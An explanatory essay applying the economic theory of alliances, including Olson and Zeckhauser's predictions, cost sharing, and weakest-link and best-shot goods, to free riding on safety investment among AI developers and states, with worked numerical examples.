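# Free riding on safety investment in coalitions of AI developers or states

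## Coalitions, public goods and free riding in AI safety

Free riding on safety investment means spending less on AI safety because someone else is already paying for it. The problem arises in coalitions, which are groups of developers or states that have agreed, formally or informally, to pursue a common safety aim while each controls its own spending. Economists have studied the same problem in military alliances since 1966, when Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser published a theory of why NATO's larger members carried so much of its cost.

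Suppose three rival developers would each gain $20 million from a training method that stops their models from helping people make weapons. The research costs $30 million, and the result will soon reach all three through publication or staff who change jobs. No firm will pay $30 million to gain $20 million, so nobody does the research, although the three together would gain $60 million from it. If the research cost $15 million, each firm would pay for it if no other firm would, but each would rather wait for another to pay.

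Safety methods do spread in this way. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a technique now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic study of insurance for AI developers, reports that firms have since refined the technique extensively and that it remains central to the most advanced systems. Companies that paid nothing towards the original research now use it. It also makes chatbots more pleasant to use, so each firm had its own reason to spend money on improving it.

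### The basic terms

A public good is something that group members cannot stop each other from using and that one member's use does not diminish. Street lighting is the usual example, because a lamp shines on everyone who passes and leaves as much light for the next person. A published safety method has the same two properties among AI developers.

Free riding means contributing less to a good because others' contributions already supply it. Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* gives the example of a passenger who dodges the subway fare and relies on everyone else to keep the trains running. (A subway is not strictly a public good, because gates can keep people out, but people can free ride on anything a group pays for jointly if they can get it without paying.) An AI developer free rides in the same way if it waits for its rivals to work out how to test whether a model could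 help someone build a biological weapon, and then runs their tests.

*The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions under which the temptation to free ride is strong. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than it gains, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The last condition matters a good deal for AI because few companies work at the frontier. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, since each sees that the project fails without him, while a thousand people will each try to leave the work to the rest. A coalition of three or four developers is closer to Hume's two neighbours, which is a reason to expect less free riding among them than among all the world's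 states.

Underprovision means that members contribute less in total than would be best for the group as a whole. If ten households each value a $100 street lamp at $30, the lamp is worth $300 to them together, but none will buy it unless they find a way to split the cost. In AI, the most likely example is exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and produces results that others can copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an undersupply of such research as something to "strongly suspect", and the evidence supports little more than suspicion.

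Safety investment is the money, staff time or computing power that a member spends, or the delay it accepts, to lower the risk from AI systems. An airline that grounds an aircraft for inspection pays its mechanics and also loses the fares. A developer that invests in safety similarly has both direct expenses and lost opportunities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that extra computing power for safety research must come either from customers, who then get less service, or from research on new capabilities, which arrive later.

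Assurance is work that gives others grounds to believe a system is safe enough. A roadworthiness certificate does this for the buyer of a used car. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several such practices for AI, including audits, incident reports and safety cases. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a given use, and gives the evidence for each step.

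### The case for calling AI safety a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether the concept of a public good is useful for advanced AI. Its sixteen authors came from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, including several in China.

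Blomquist and colleagues answer with a qualified yes. Once a developer has made a system safer, the protection extends well beyond its own country, and nobody can confine it to those who paid. Research findings also spread because the field has long published openly, though a company can withhold them for a time. The costs, however, stay with whoever did the work. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect companies, research institutions and states to invest too little, each counting on the others. The one exception they allow is a "privileged group", in which a great power gains so much from safety that it may pay for it regardless of what others do. They add that great powers acting alone may also set off a race.

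The argument applies better to safe AI itself than to the means of producing it. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are scarce, and their owners can withhold them. Competing states also have a motive to keep some research secret. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, helps a developer oversee its systems but may also help it build more powerful ones. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Incident response protocols, shutdown mechanisms and testing protocols are easier to separate from capabilities.

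The paper also identifies a danger in the label itself. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build the most advanced systems may feel less responsible for it, and a company that expects to give away its discoveries has less reason to fund them. The paper relies on theory and analogies with other fields. These give good reason to look for free riding in AI safety, but the paper does not measure any.

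Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about markets. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and do not appear in the developer's accounts. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and it is unclear how well existing liability law will cope with them. Competition also discourages safety work, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments that see AI as economically and strategically important face much the same choice.

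Competition sometimes encourages safety work, however. Chatbots that invent facts put business customers off, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem, and the firm that solved it would gain a large advantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes such problems from rare catastrophes, where precautions bring no dependable commercial reward. If free riding is a serious problem in AI safety, it should be worst for these rare catastrophes.

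### Free riding, corner-cutting and broken promises

Much of what Bengio and colleagues describe is better described as cutting corners than as free riding. A developer that releases a model before finishing its tests imposes risk on others in order to get ahead, and it might do so even if no other company had spent anything on safety. Press reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or run them only after release, are evidence of corner-cutting but provide little evidence of whether those firms rely on their rivals' research.

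The two are easy to tell apart when the contribution is money. A firm that gives nothing to a joint research fund creates no new danger by keeping its money. They are harder to tell apart when the contribution is restraint. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Juvshik argued that companies that carried on would pull ahead of those that paused, and would also free ride on the safer development the pause made possible. Both points are right, but they describe different motives, and a firm could have either without the other.

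The slowdown that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for in September 2026 involves the same mixture of shared risk and competition. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any leading company could in theory slow down immediately, but the proposals depend on the companies acting together. A company that ignored such an agreement would benefit from its rivals' caution while adding to everyone's risk. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the hazard that a racing firm creates for others from the contest for the prize, and only the hazard resembles a public good.

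Breaking a promise also differs from free riding. A developer that agrees to wait for an outside audit and then releases its model early has broken its word, whatever its motive, but a developer can free ride for years without breaking a promise if it never made one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the inability to make credible commitments separately from free riding. One of its examples is a 2023 US executive order, later rescinded by President Trump, that required companies building powerful models to share safety information with the government. Rescinding it was a lawful change of policy, but any partner that had counted on the order could no longer do so.

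The distinction matters because each failure needs a different remedy. To counter free riding, a coalition needs a way to share the cost, such as a formula for members' dues or a benefit that only contributors receive. Compulsory insurance could do this indirectly. If all frontier developers had to insure themselves through one mutual company that paid for safety research, every developer would help fund the research through its premiums.

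Sharing costs does much less to prevent corner-cutting. A firm with free access to the best safety methods may still skip two weeks of testing when a rival is about to launch. Liability for the harm might deter it, as might a minimum standard that also binds the rival. Inspection and penalties are the remedy for broken promises, but inspection doesn't help if the members promised too little. Inspection also costs money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a group that has to pay for monitoring and punishment gets its good less efficiently than one whose members contribute willingly.

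Proposals sometimes apply the remedy for one failure to another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as one way for AI companies to avoid a race to the bottom. Joint research would usefully make caution less burdensome. But the reward for winning the race would be as large as before, and each company could now free ride on the joint research by contributing less than its share.

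### The coalitions

Several AI coalitions already exist or are being planned. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, an industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced models. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three companies are now planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. A looser group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the Seoul summit of May 2024, promising to publish their plans for managing severe risks.

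Since November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has linked public bodies that test AI models. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has produced a code of conduct for developers, and many companies file transparency reports under it. The *International AI Safety Report* has an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

### What would count as evidence

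A coalition member that spends little on safety may be free riding, but it may also think the risk is small or not care about it. A start-up that is losing money quickly may fear bankruptcy more than a catastrophe. A developer can also spend too little without being in a coalition. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to other businesses and may underinvest because it does not receive the full value of the safety it provides. If no member of a coalition spends anything on safety, the group has a free rider problem even though no member is benefiting from another's spending.

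In one survey of machine-learning researchers, 70 percent of respondents wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. This suggests that they see underinvestment in safety, but it does not identify the cause.

A free rider spends less on safety than it would if its partners spent nothing. For example, a developer that would spend $10 million a year on testing tools on its own might spend only $4 million because its partners already spend $20 million. The $6 million difference is free riding. Another developer might spend $4 million in either case because it cares less about safety, so spending in a single year can't distinguish the two.

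If its partners spend more on safety, a free rider spends less, while a developer uninterested in safety carries on as before. A firm under pressure to cut corners may well spend more on safety when its rivals do, because it then has less to fear from falling behind. Bengio and colleagues describe something like this among states, which face more pressure to put speed ahead of safety if other countries do not seem to be taking comparable measures.

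The first sign of free riding to look for is a member spending less on safety when its partners spend more. An alarming accident may hide free riding by pushing every budget up at once. Lower spending may also reflect sensible cooperation, if partners have agreed to divide the work and one stops building a certain kind of test because another has taken it on. The best evidence comes from cases where a partner's spending changed for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a change of government or a budget crisis.

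The theory of alliances also predicts that the members with most at stake will pay a larger share of the cost than they receive of the benefit. A developer that receives half the benefit of a joint fund and pays half the cost is paying a proportionate share, even if smaller companies pay less. If it pays 70 percent, the others are getting some of their safety at its expense. In AI the benefit is hard to measure, and revenue or market share is only a rough substitute. A large company may also pay extra willingly, because the money buys it influence over standards that its smaller rivals will have to follow.

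## The economic theory of alliances and its two predictions

In the summer of 1965, Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser were working at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that RAND asked them for an argument to show America's NATO allies why they should spend more on the common defence. They concluded instead that the allies were spending about as much as the United States should expect, which greatly disappointed their superiors.

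In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treat an alliance as a group of states that jointly supply themselves with a public good, protection from a common enemy. Each state sets its own budget in its own interest. The model predicts that the alliance will provide too little protection and that the members with the most at stake will pay more than their share. Economists call the second prediction the exploitation hypothesis.

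### How each member decides

Suppose a developer has $100 million to divide between safety research, which every member of its coalition can use, and everything else, and that it prefers to spend a tenth of its resources on the research. (Its utility is 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln G, where x is its other spending and G is the coalition's total research spending.) On its own, it would spend $10 million on research, because beyond that point it values another dollar of research less than another dollar of other spending.

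If a partner spends $10 million on research that the developer can use, the developer is as well placed as if it had $110 million and had already spent $10 million of it on research. It would want to spend a tenth of the $110 million, or $11 million, on research, so it adds only $1 million of its own. An ally's spending therefore works like extra income, most of which goes on other things. The comparison fails when partners supply more research than the developer would want even with the larger income. The developer can't sell the excess back, so it contributes nothing.

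Repeating the calculation for every possible level of partner spending gives the developer's reaction curve. In this example, the developer spends $10 million minus 90 cents for every dollar its partner spends. The partner has a reaction curve too, and the equilibrium is the point where the two curves cross, because neither wants to change its budget there given the other's. Two identical developers would each spend about $5.3 million.

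Two members' reaction curves do not cross when one member wants so much more of the good than the other that it pays for all of it. The alliance then has exactly as much of the good as that member would have bought alone.

### Why the total is too low

An example with three developers of different sizes illustrates the shortfall. Each unit of shared safety research costs $1 million. In millions of dollars, G units are worth 6 ln G to the largest developer, 3 ln G to the middle one and ln G to the smallest. The logarithm makes each unit worth less than the one before. When the coalition has G units, one more is worth roughly 6/G to the largest developer, 3/G to the middle one and 1/G to the smallest.

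Each developer is willing to buy research until the next unit is worth only the $1 million it costs. Alone, the largest developer would buy six units, the middle one would buy three and the smallest would buy one. Together, the largest still wants six units in total. In equilibrium it buys all six and the other two buy none, because a seventh unit would be worth only about $500,000 to the middle developer and $170,000 to the smallest.

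As a group, the three developers would do best with ten units. The combined value to them of another unit is $10/G million, which is about $1.67 million at six units and falls to the unit's $1 million cost at ten. The largest developer stops at six because it would bear the whole cost of a seventh unit and receive only 60 percent of the benefit.

Olson and Zeckhauser's general rule uses each member's marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of money it would give up for one more unit of the good. A member that contributes independently stops when its own rate equals the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The best stopping point for the group is where the members' rates add up to the marginal cost. If the other members place any value on more of the good, that sum is still above the marginal cost when a contributor stops.

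The shortfall grows with the number of members. Suppose four developers each have the $100 million budget and the preferences described above. Each spends about $2.7 million, for a total of $10.8 million, barely more than the $10 million that one of them would have spent alone. The best total for the four jointly is $40 million, or $10 million each. As more such developers join, the equilibrium total would keep rising but never exceed about $11.1 million, while the best total would rise by $10 million with each new member.

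James Buchanan and Milton Kafoglis questioned in 1963 whether independent decisions always produce too little of a collective good. Using vaccination as their example, they argued that people who decide separately may spend as much as an ideal collective plan would, or more. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, reply that the examples depend on some people's vaccinations doing more than others' to protect the rest of the population. If everyone decides alone, many of the shots go to the wrong people, and society can spend more for less immunity. In special cases independent decisions can yield more immunity than the ideal plan would, but everyone would still gain from producing more of it by the same inefficient method.

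A coalition's budget can be a misleading measure of its safety, because three developers that each build the same test for dangerous capabilities may spend a great deal and still have too little protection. In their 1967 paper, Olson and Zeckhauser recommend that allies specialise, with the United States perhaps supplying NATO's missiles, Britain its navy and Turkey its infantry, though they accept that states often prefer to be self-sufficient.

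### Why the largest member overpays

The largest of the three developers receives 60 percent of the benefit of the shared research and pays all of the cost. Olson and Zeckhauser explain this pattern with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. If both kept buying as much defence as they did before the alliance, each would have more than it was willing to pay for at the margin, so both would cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to the amount it wants. That is more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis cuts its spending to zero.

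This simple version leaves out the effect of the free defence on each country's income. Including it makes the burden less lopsided but still not proportionate. Suppose that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income of Little Atlantis and is otherwise identical. A proportionate split, in which Big Atlantis pays twice as much for defence, would not last. Both countries enjoy the same total defence, and another unit costs them the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people there. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less.

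A developer whose budget is only 5 percent larger than its partner's can contribute nearly three times as much. With the preferences used earlier, a developer with a budget of $105 million spends about $7.9 million on research, while its partner, with $100 million, spends about $2.9 million. If the richer developer's budget exceeded $111 million, its partner would spend nothing. These figures depend on the formula chosen, and with other preferences contributions would vary less with budget.

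A grant from the richer developer to the poorer one would not raise total spending on safety research if both still contributed afterwards, because the recipient would spend more and the donor would cut back by the same amount. This result holds whenever a transfer leaves the set of contributors unchanged. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) discusses the result and studies what happens when the set changes. An unconditional subsidy to smaller members of an AI coalition may therefore achieve very little.

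In this theory, a "large" member is one that places a high value on the good. Members usually do so because they are wealthy, but a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a richer country far away, and it will then carry more than its share of the burden. Similarly, the largest AI company need not be the one that spends the most on safety research. A smaller company could spend more if it has more to lose from an accident or if its founders worry more about catastrophe.

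Olson (2008) uses the phrase "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics. In the example, the largest developer is exploited only in comparison with an arrangement in which everyone pays in proportion to benefit. It pays $6 million with or without partners, so the partners cost it nothing. According to *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (1987), a later reassessment of the theory, the meaning of the claim that America's allies were free riders was also still very much in doubt after twenty years.

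### Sharing the cost of every unit

Olson and Zeckhauser's main remedy is marginal cost sharing, in which every member pays a fixed percentage of the cost of each additional unit of defence. NATO already paid for shared depots and pipelines in roughly this way. The economist Thomas Schelling had proposed something similar for the alliance as a whole. He would have fixed each country's share and left the total open, so a country with a 10 percent share would get ten dollars' worth of defence for every dollar it spent.

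Suppose the three developers agree to pay 60, 30 and 10 percent of the cost of every unit. The largest now pays $600,000 per unit and wants more units until another is worth only $600,000 to it, which happens when 6/G = 0.6, or G = 10. The middle developer pays $300,000 per unit and the smallest pays $100,000. They also want ten units, since 3/G = 0.3 and 1/G = 0.1 when G = 10. All three would vote for the same budget, and it is the best one for the group.

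However, they would not all vote for the agreement itself. The largest developer would pay $6 million as before and get ten units instead of six. The other two would go from paying nothing to paying $3 million and $1 million, which is more than the four extra units are worth to them. The table compares this agreement with one that shares only the cost of the four extra units.

| Millions of dollars | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Total |
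|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays with no agreement (6 units) | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Pays if all 10 units are shared 60/30/10 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Gain or loss from that agreement | +3.1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Pays if only the extra 4 units are shared 60/30/10 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Gain from that agreement | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

In a Lindahl equilibrium, each member pays according to its marginal benefit. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) show in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash* that this leaves every country better off than independent choice when incomes are not too unequal or there are many countries. Four equal developers that each paid a quarter of every unit would all gain from raising the total to $40 million. Frontier AI has few developers, and they differ greatly in size, so the smaller ones may well resist a fee proportional to benefit.

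Sharing the cost of only the extra units avoids this objection. Everyone gains, which fits Olson and Zeckhauser's claim that a group buying too little can always find a change that benefits all its members. But the largest developer must still pay for the first six units itself, so it has an incentive to claim beforehand that it would have bought only three.

Any formula based on benefit faces a similar problem, because members gain by understating how much they value the good. Olson and Zeckhauser assume that the members' preferences are known. Visible measures such as revenue or computing power are harder to misstate, but members may disagree about which one to use. Zeckhauser compares two groups of farmers who overgraze a common pasture. In the first, four farmers with four sheep each easily agree to keep three each, since none has grounds to ask for a better deal than the others. In the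 second, one farmer has a few ordinary sheep, another has a larger breed and a third has an elephant. Each proposes the rule that suits him best, and they never agree.

Other schemes that look fair can lead to overproduction. In the 1967 paper, Olson and Zeckhauser consider a rule under which every member pays the others whatever their contributions are worth to it. A member that produces another unit then receives the full value of that unit, counting its own benefit and the payments from the others. It also owes the others less, because the more of the good it already has, the less their contributions are worth to it. This saving comes on top of the unit's full value, so members produce too much.

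Members could also merge. A union takes account of the benefit to everyone inside it, so Olson and Zeckhauser thought even a union of NATO's smaller members would help. If the four equal developers combined into two pairs, each with a joint budget, their total would rise from $10.8 million to about $21 million, and a full merger would bring it to $40 million. Rival companies probably wouldn't merge for this purpose, but they might pool just their safety budgets.

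### Danger, private benefits and distrust

Olson and Zeckhauser describe conditions, such as extreme danger, under which the burden need not fall so heavily on the largest member. A country fighting for survival may put every additional resource into defence, so help from an ally does not lead it to cut its own effort. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even though American mobilisation greatly strengthened the Allied side. Total spending is still too low in such cases, because each country ignores the value of its spending to the others. If AI developers came to regard a catastrophe as imminent, the smaller ones might stop relying on the largest, but the coalition could still spend too little.

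A member also has a reason to spend more when its contribution brings it private benefits, which its partners do not share. In 1964 Portugal, one of NATO's poorest members, spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence, a larger share than Britain or France, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. The troops it raised for that war may also have added to NATO's strength. Economists use the term "joint products" when one contribution produces both private and shared benefits.

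Paradoxically, a decline in friendship among allies can raise their contributions. Allies that distrust one another may keep larger forces in case they have to fight each other, and those forces also help deter the common enemy. But suspicious allies coordinate badly, so each dollar buys less, and beyond some point their quarrels would ruin the alliance. Within those limits, Olson and Zeckhauser thought the United States should not hope for too much unity in its common ventures, because unity might prove "extremely expensive".

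The paradox carries over to AI only in part. A developer that doubts its rivals' test results will pay for its own tests, and everyone benefits if it publishes the results. But distrust may also lead it to keep the results secret, and then its spending doesn't help the coalition. Troops deter an enemy even if their government keeps its plans secret, whereas other members can't use research until it is shared with them.

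### Appeals to fairness, threats and the model's assumptions

If small members contribute little because it suits their interests, telling them they ought to give more is unlikely to work. Olson and Zeckhauser considered American appeals for "fair" shares ineffective and likely to cause lasting resentment. They also thought the appeals were misplaced, because the differences in spending did not come from differences in morals. They recommended changing the incentives instead. Half a century later, Zeckhauser acknowledged that the largest member can sometimes press the others into paying more, especially when the sums are small and an appeal to everyone to pitch in carries more weight. A few million dollars for a joint testing fund might be such a case, but months of delay to a product launch would not be.

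The model assumes that members choose their budgets independently, each taking the others' spending as given. It also assumes that there is one common good, that its level depends on the sum of the contributions, and that the members agree on what it is. If they disagreed, one member could pay more in return for influence over policy. Olson and Zeckhauser expected such trades to make the burden even more uneven, since a member that gets the policy it wants will value the alliance more and contribute more.

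The two predictions also assume that members do not bargain over shares by making threats. In the three-developer example, the largest would gain if it could commit to spending nothing, because the middle developer would then buy three units. The largest would lose research worth about $4.2 million to it but save $6 million, and the coalition's research would fall by half. But nobody would believe the threat, because even after the middle developer had paid for three units, a fourth would be worth more to the largest than it cost. The middle developer therefore does better to wait for the largest to spend.

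Olson and Zeckhauser argue that small members have the advantage in bargaining over contributions. A large member loses more by withholding its own contribution, and it gains less from winning the bargain because a small ally has little to add. Signing a treaty that doesn't settle who pays weakens the large member further, because that member can no longer threaten to leave the others undefended. An AI coalition that wants its smaller members to pay should therefore agree on each member's share of the cost before promising them access to the results.

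The economic theory of alliances leaves out bargaining mainly because allies want one another to survive, which makes a threat to abandon a member hard to believe. This reasoning fits AI developers poorly. Firms in a concentrated industry benefit when a competitor fails, and a frontier developer would likewise weaken a competitor by withholding its safety methods from a company that had not helped pay for them. Its threat to do so is therefore more believable than a similar threat among NATO members. But like an ally, the developer would also face a risk from carrying out the threat, because its rival might release a dangerous system without those methods.

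## Which AI safety work is a collective good

Olson and Zeckhauser's two predictions apply to a good that every member enjoys in full and whose level is the sum of the members' contributions. Much AI safety work does not fit this description. A developer that tests its own model keeps part of the benefit, and several careful developers may not make up for one careless one. How well the predictions apply therefore depends on how much of the benefit the contributor keeps and how contributions combine.

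### Joint products

Economists revised the theory of alliances after the mid-1960s, when NATO's behaviour stopped matching many of the theory's predictions. Todd Sandler and others argued that defence spending buys several things at once. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) gives military examples. Nuclear deterrence is a pure public good, since a believable threat to retaliate protects eighteen allies as effectively as fifteen. Conventional troops are an impure public good, because their government can decline to send them to an ally's border, and because an army of a given size defends each stretch of border less well as the border gets longer. Britain's campaign against terrorism in Northern Ireland mostly benefited Britain.

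A safety team at an AI company produces a similar mixture. Any number of developers can use a method the team publishes. In an emergency, its specialists can help only one competitor at a time. When they fix the company's own chatbot, the company keeps most of the benefit.

In the three-developer example, the developers valued G units of shared research at 6 ln G, 3 ln G and ln G million dollars, and each unit cost $1 million. The largest developer bought six units, the other two bought none, and the best total for the group was ten. Suppose each unit now also brings its buyer $400,000 of private benefit, perhaps through a more reliable product. The net cost to the buyer falls to $600,000 per unit, so the largest developer buys until 6/G = 0.6, which gives ten units. The best total for the group also rises, to 10/0.6, or about 16.7 units, so the coalition gets more research than before but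 still only 60 percent of the best amount.

The largest developer also still pays for everything. With ten units available, another unit is worth $300,000 to the middle developer, so it would need a private return of more than $700,000 to buy one. The smallest would need more than $900,000. Private returns can be that high at first and then fall, as when a start-up's first security audit wins it customers that a tenth audit would not. When they are, every developer buys a few units for the private return, and the burden evens out.

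Sandler and Murdoch express this as the share of the benefits from a member's spending that are excludable, meaning the member can keep them from others. The closer this share is to one, the less others can free ride and the better each member's payments match what it receives. In 1967, for example, NATO moved from a strategy of nuclear retaliation to one that also relied on conventional troops. An ally that let its troops run down could then become the weak point that drew an attack.

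### Weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, questioned the assumption that contributions to a public good simply add up. Sometimes the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and sometimes only the largest matters. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. They are a summation good if the strength of a wall depends on all the builders' work together, a weakest-link good if the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, and a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

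Suppose safety depends on the least careful of the three developers, because a disaster at any of them would harm them all. The smallest developer stops at one unit of safety work, because a second would cost more than the developer would gain from it. The others gain nothing by going further, because their extra units don't raise the lowest level. One more unit at all three developers costs $3 million in total, and the group would do best at about 3.3 units each.

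Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is much milder for weakest-link goods than for summation goods, which is true if the members are alike. With a weakest-link good, three equal developers with the same combined valuation would each choose the best level, 3.3 units, because a member that skimps reduces its own protection along with everyone else's. If the good depended on the sum of their contributions, the same three would provide 3.3 units in total when ten would be best. But the unequal developers reach less than a third of the best level in the weakest-link case, compared with 60 percent in the summation case. AI developers differ greatly in size and in how much they worry about disasters, so Hirshleifer's result may not apply to them.

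The largest developer can improve the outcome by funding safety work at the smallest. If it pays for two more units there and two more of its own, the middle developer will match them, and all three will reach three units. This costs the largest developer $4 million and brings it about $6.6 million in benefits. With a summation good, a grant to a smaller member may only replace the donor's own spending, but here it pays for work that nobody else can do. The donor must tie the money to safety, since the smallest developer would spend an unconditional grant on something else. If the smallest developer expects help, it may also skip the one unit it would otherwise have bought itself.

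The members also face a coordination problem, because none wants to do more than it expects from the member doing least. All three could get stuck at half a unit each, although all would prefer one unit each. Varian shows that members avoid this if they choose in turn and can see what the others have done. Regular disclosure of safety work would therefore help even if nobody enforced a minimum.

Varian also finds that adding members can raise the level of a summation good, because a newcomer may be more willing to contribute than any existing member, and can lower the level of a weakest-link good, because a newcomer may be less willing. A coalition that admits every developer could therefore gain research and still become less safe, though a careless developer is no less dangerous outside it. For weakest-link goods, Varian recommends a legal standard of due care, under which a member that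 falls short pays for the others' losses if the system fails. Making members pay for failures however careful they were does not generally produce the right level of effort.

If a single success is enough and only the largest project counts, the largest developer may buy six units while the others buy none. But if the middle developer has already bought three, the largest does better to buy none. Using those three units is worth about $6.6 million to it, while its own six-unit project would bring about $4.75 million after costs. With a summation good, it would have bought three more units to reach six, but here it would have to buy all six itself.

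The group may therefore end up with six units or with only three, when ten would be best. Varian leaves out the three-unit outcome because he treats best-shot and summation goods as equivalent, with the keenest member doing all the work. Hirshleifer expected underprovision to be most severe for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports laboratory results consistent with this.

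The economist Scott Barrett used similar categories for global public goods in his book *Why Cooperate?* Defence against asteroids depends on the single best effort, so one country may well provide it alone. Disease eradication and the securing of nuclear materials depend on the weakest link, and limiting climate change depends on countries' combined effort. Barrett added two more categories. Mutual restraint, such as not using nuclear weapons, requires no shared budget but is hard to enforce. Coordination, such as agreeing on how to measure time, is usually easy to enforce once enough countries have joined.

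The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's scheme to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. It classed the technical problem of controlling such a system as a single best effort, which some country would probably attempt alone if there were no race. It expected mutual restraint to be harder, because each government would be tempted to keep the technology's benefits for itself. The same distinction applies to companies, which have led development so far. One company could solve the control problem for all of them, but restraint requires every company to take part.

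### Seven kinds of safety work

The table applies these distinctions to seven kinds of AI safety work. Alignment research aims to make systems act as their developers intend. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Work | Who benefits | Can members exclude outsiders? | How contributions combine | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
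| Published alignment research | All developers and the public | No | Best shot for breakthroughs, sum for refinements | Those with most at stake pay and the rest wait |
| Shared evaluations | Developers, regulators and the public | Partly, if the test questions stay secret | Best shot for one danger, sum across dangers | Large members build most of the tests and shape them |
| Incident and threat information | Anyone open to the same fault or attack | Yes, for a while | Sum, or best shot for a single warning | Members take more than they report unless access depends on reporting |
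| Security of model weights | The owner first, then anyone a thief could harm | From tools and advice, but not from the lower risk | Weakest link among comparable models | Owners spend heavily, with gaps at the weaker firms |
| Assurance of one's own model | The developer, its customers and the public | Largely, since the results cover one model | Separately for each model, weakest link for catastrophes | Plenty of testing, too little of it rigorous |
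| Standards | Those who follow them and those they protect | From the drafting, but seldom from the text | Coordination for formats, weakest link for costly rules | Quick agreement on formats, poor compliance with costly rules |
| Holding back a release | The public and, often, rivals | No | Mutual restraint | Too little restraint unless it binds rivals too |

Published alignment research comes closest to a pure public good, but it is less clear how contributions to it combine. Blomquist and colleagues treat advances in robustness and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, as best-shot goods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits only partly, since many firms refined it after the original paper. Parallel attempts also have value when success is uncertain. If three independent teams each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem, the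 chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent.

A breakthrough also protects only the systems that developers apply it to. One company may solve a problem for everyone, but another can still release a dangerous model because it finds the solution too slow or expensive to use. Research that begins as a best-shot good can thus become a weakest-link problem, and a coalition that funds only the research leaves the problem of adoption unsolved.

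Shared evaluations are harder to classify because one member's use can diminish the good. If a developer trains a model on published questions, the test loses its value for everyone. Keeping the questions secret prevents this and lets the coalition exclude non-members. Blomquist and colleagues think evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning are hard to separate from capabilities, so members will be less willing to share such tests with a rival.

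Incident and threat information gives a coalition more leverage over free riders. A warning about a new attack is easy to pass on, but members can withhold it from anyone who has not contributed. Economists call such a good a club good. According to *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), individual and group interests are typically easy to align for club goods, because their supply is not limited and the group can restrict them to contributors. However, a company that reports an incident may embarrass itself while others benefit. Making access to shared information conditional on reporting gives the company a reason to report anyway. But withholding an urgent warning from a non-member may also endanger members, so the coalition would sometimes have to make exceptions.

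Weight security resembles Barrett's example of nuclear materials, since a thief who wants a powerful model will look for the least protected one. Developers have a strong private reason to prevent theft because the weights are among their most valuable property, but this doesn't lead them to count the full harm a stolen model could do to others. Better protection at one company may also send thieves to another, in which case part of each firm's spending only diverts theft to other firms. This could push spending up, the opposite of free riding. Helping the weaker firms improve their security avoids this problem, as in the weakest-link example, but it does little if the weights of a comparable model are freely available.

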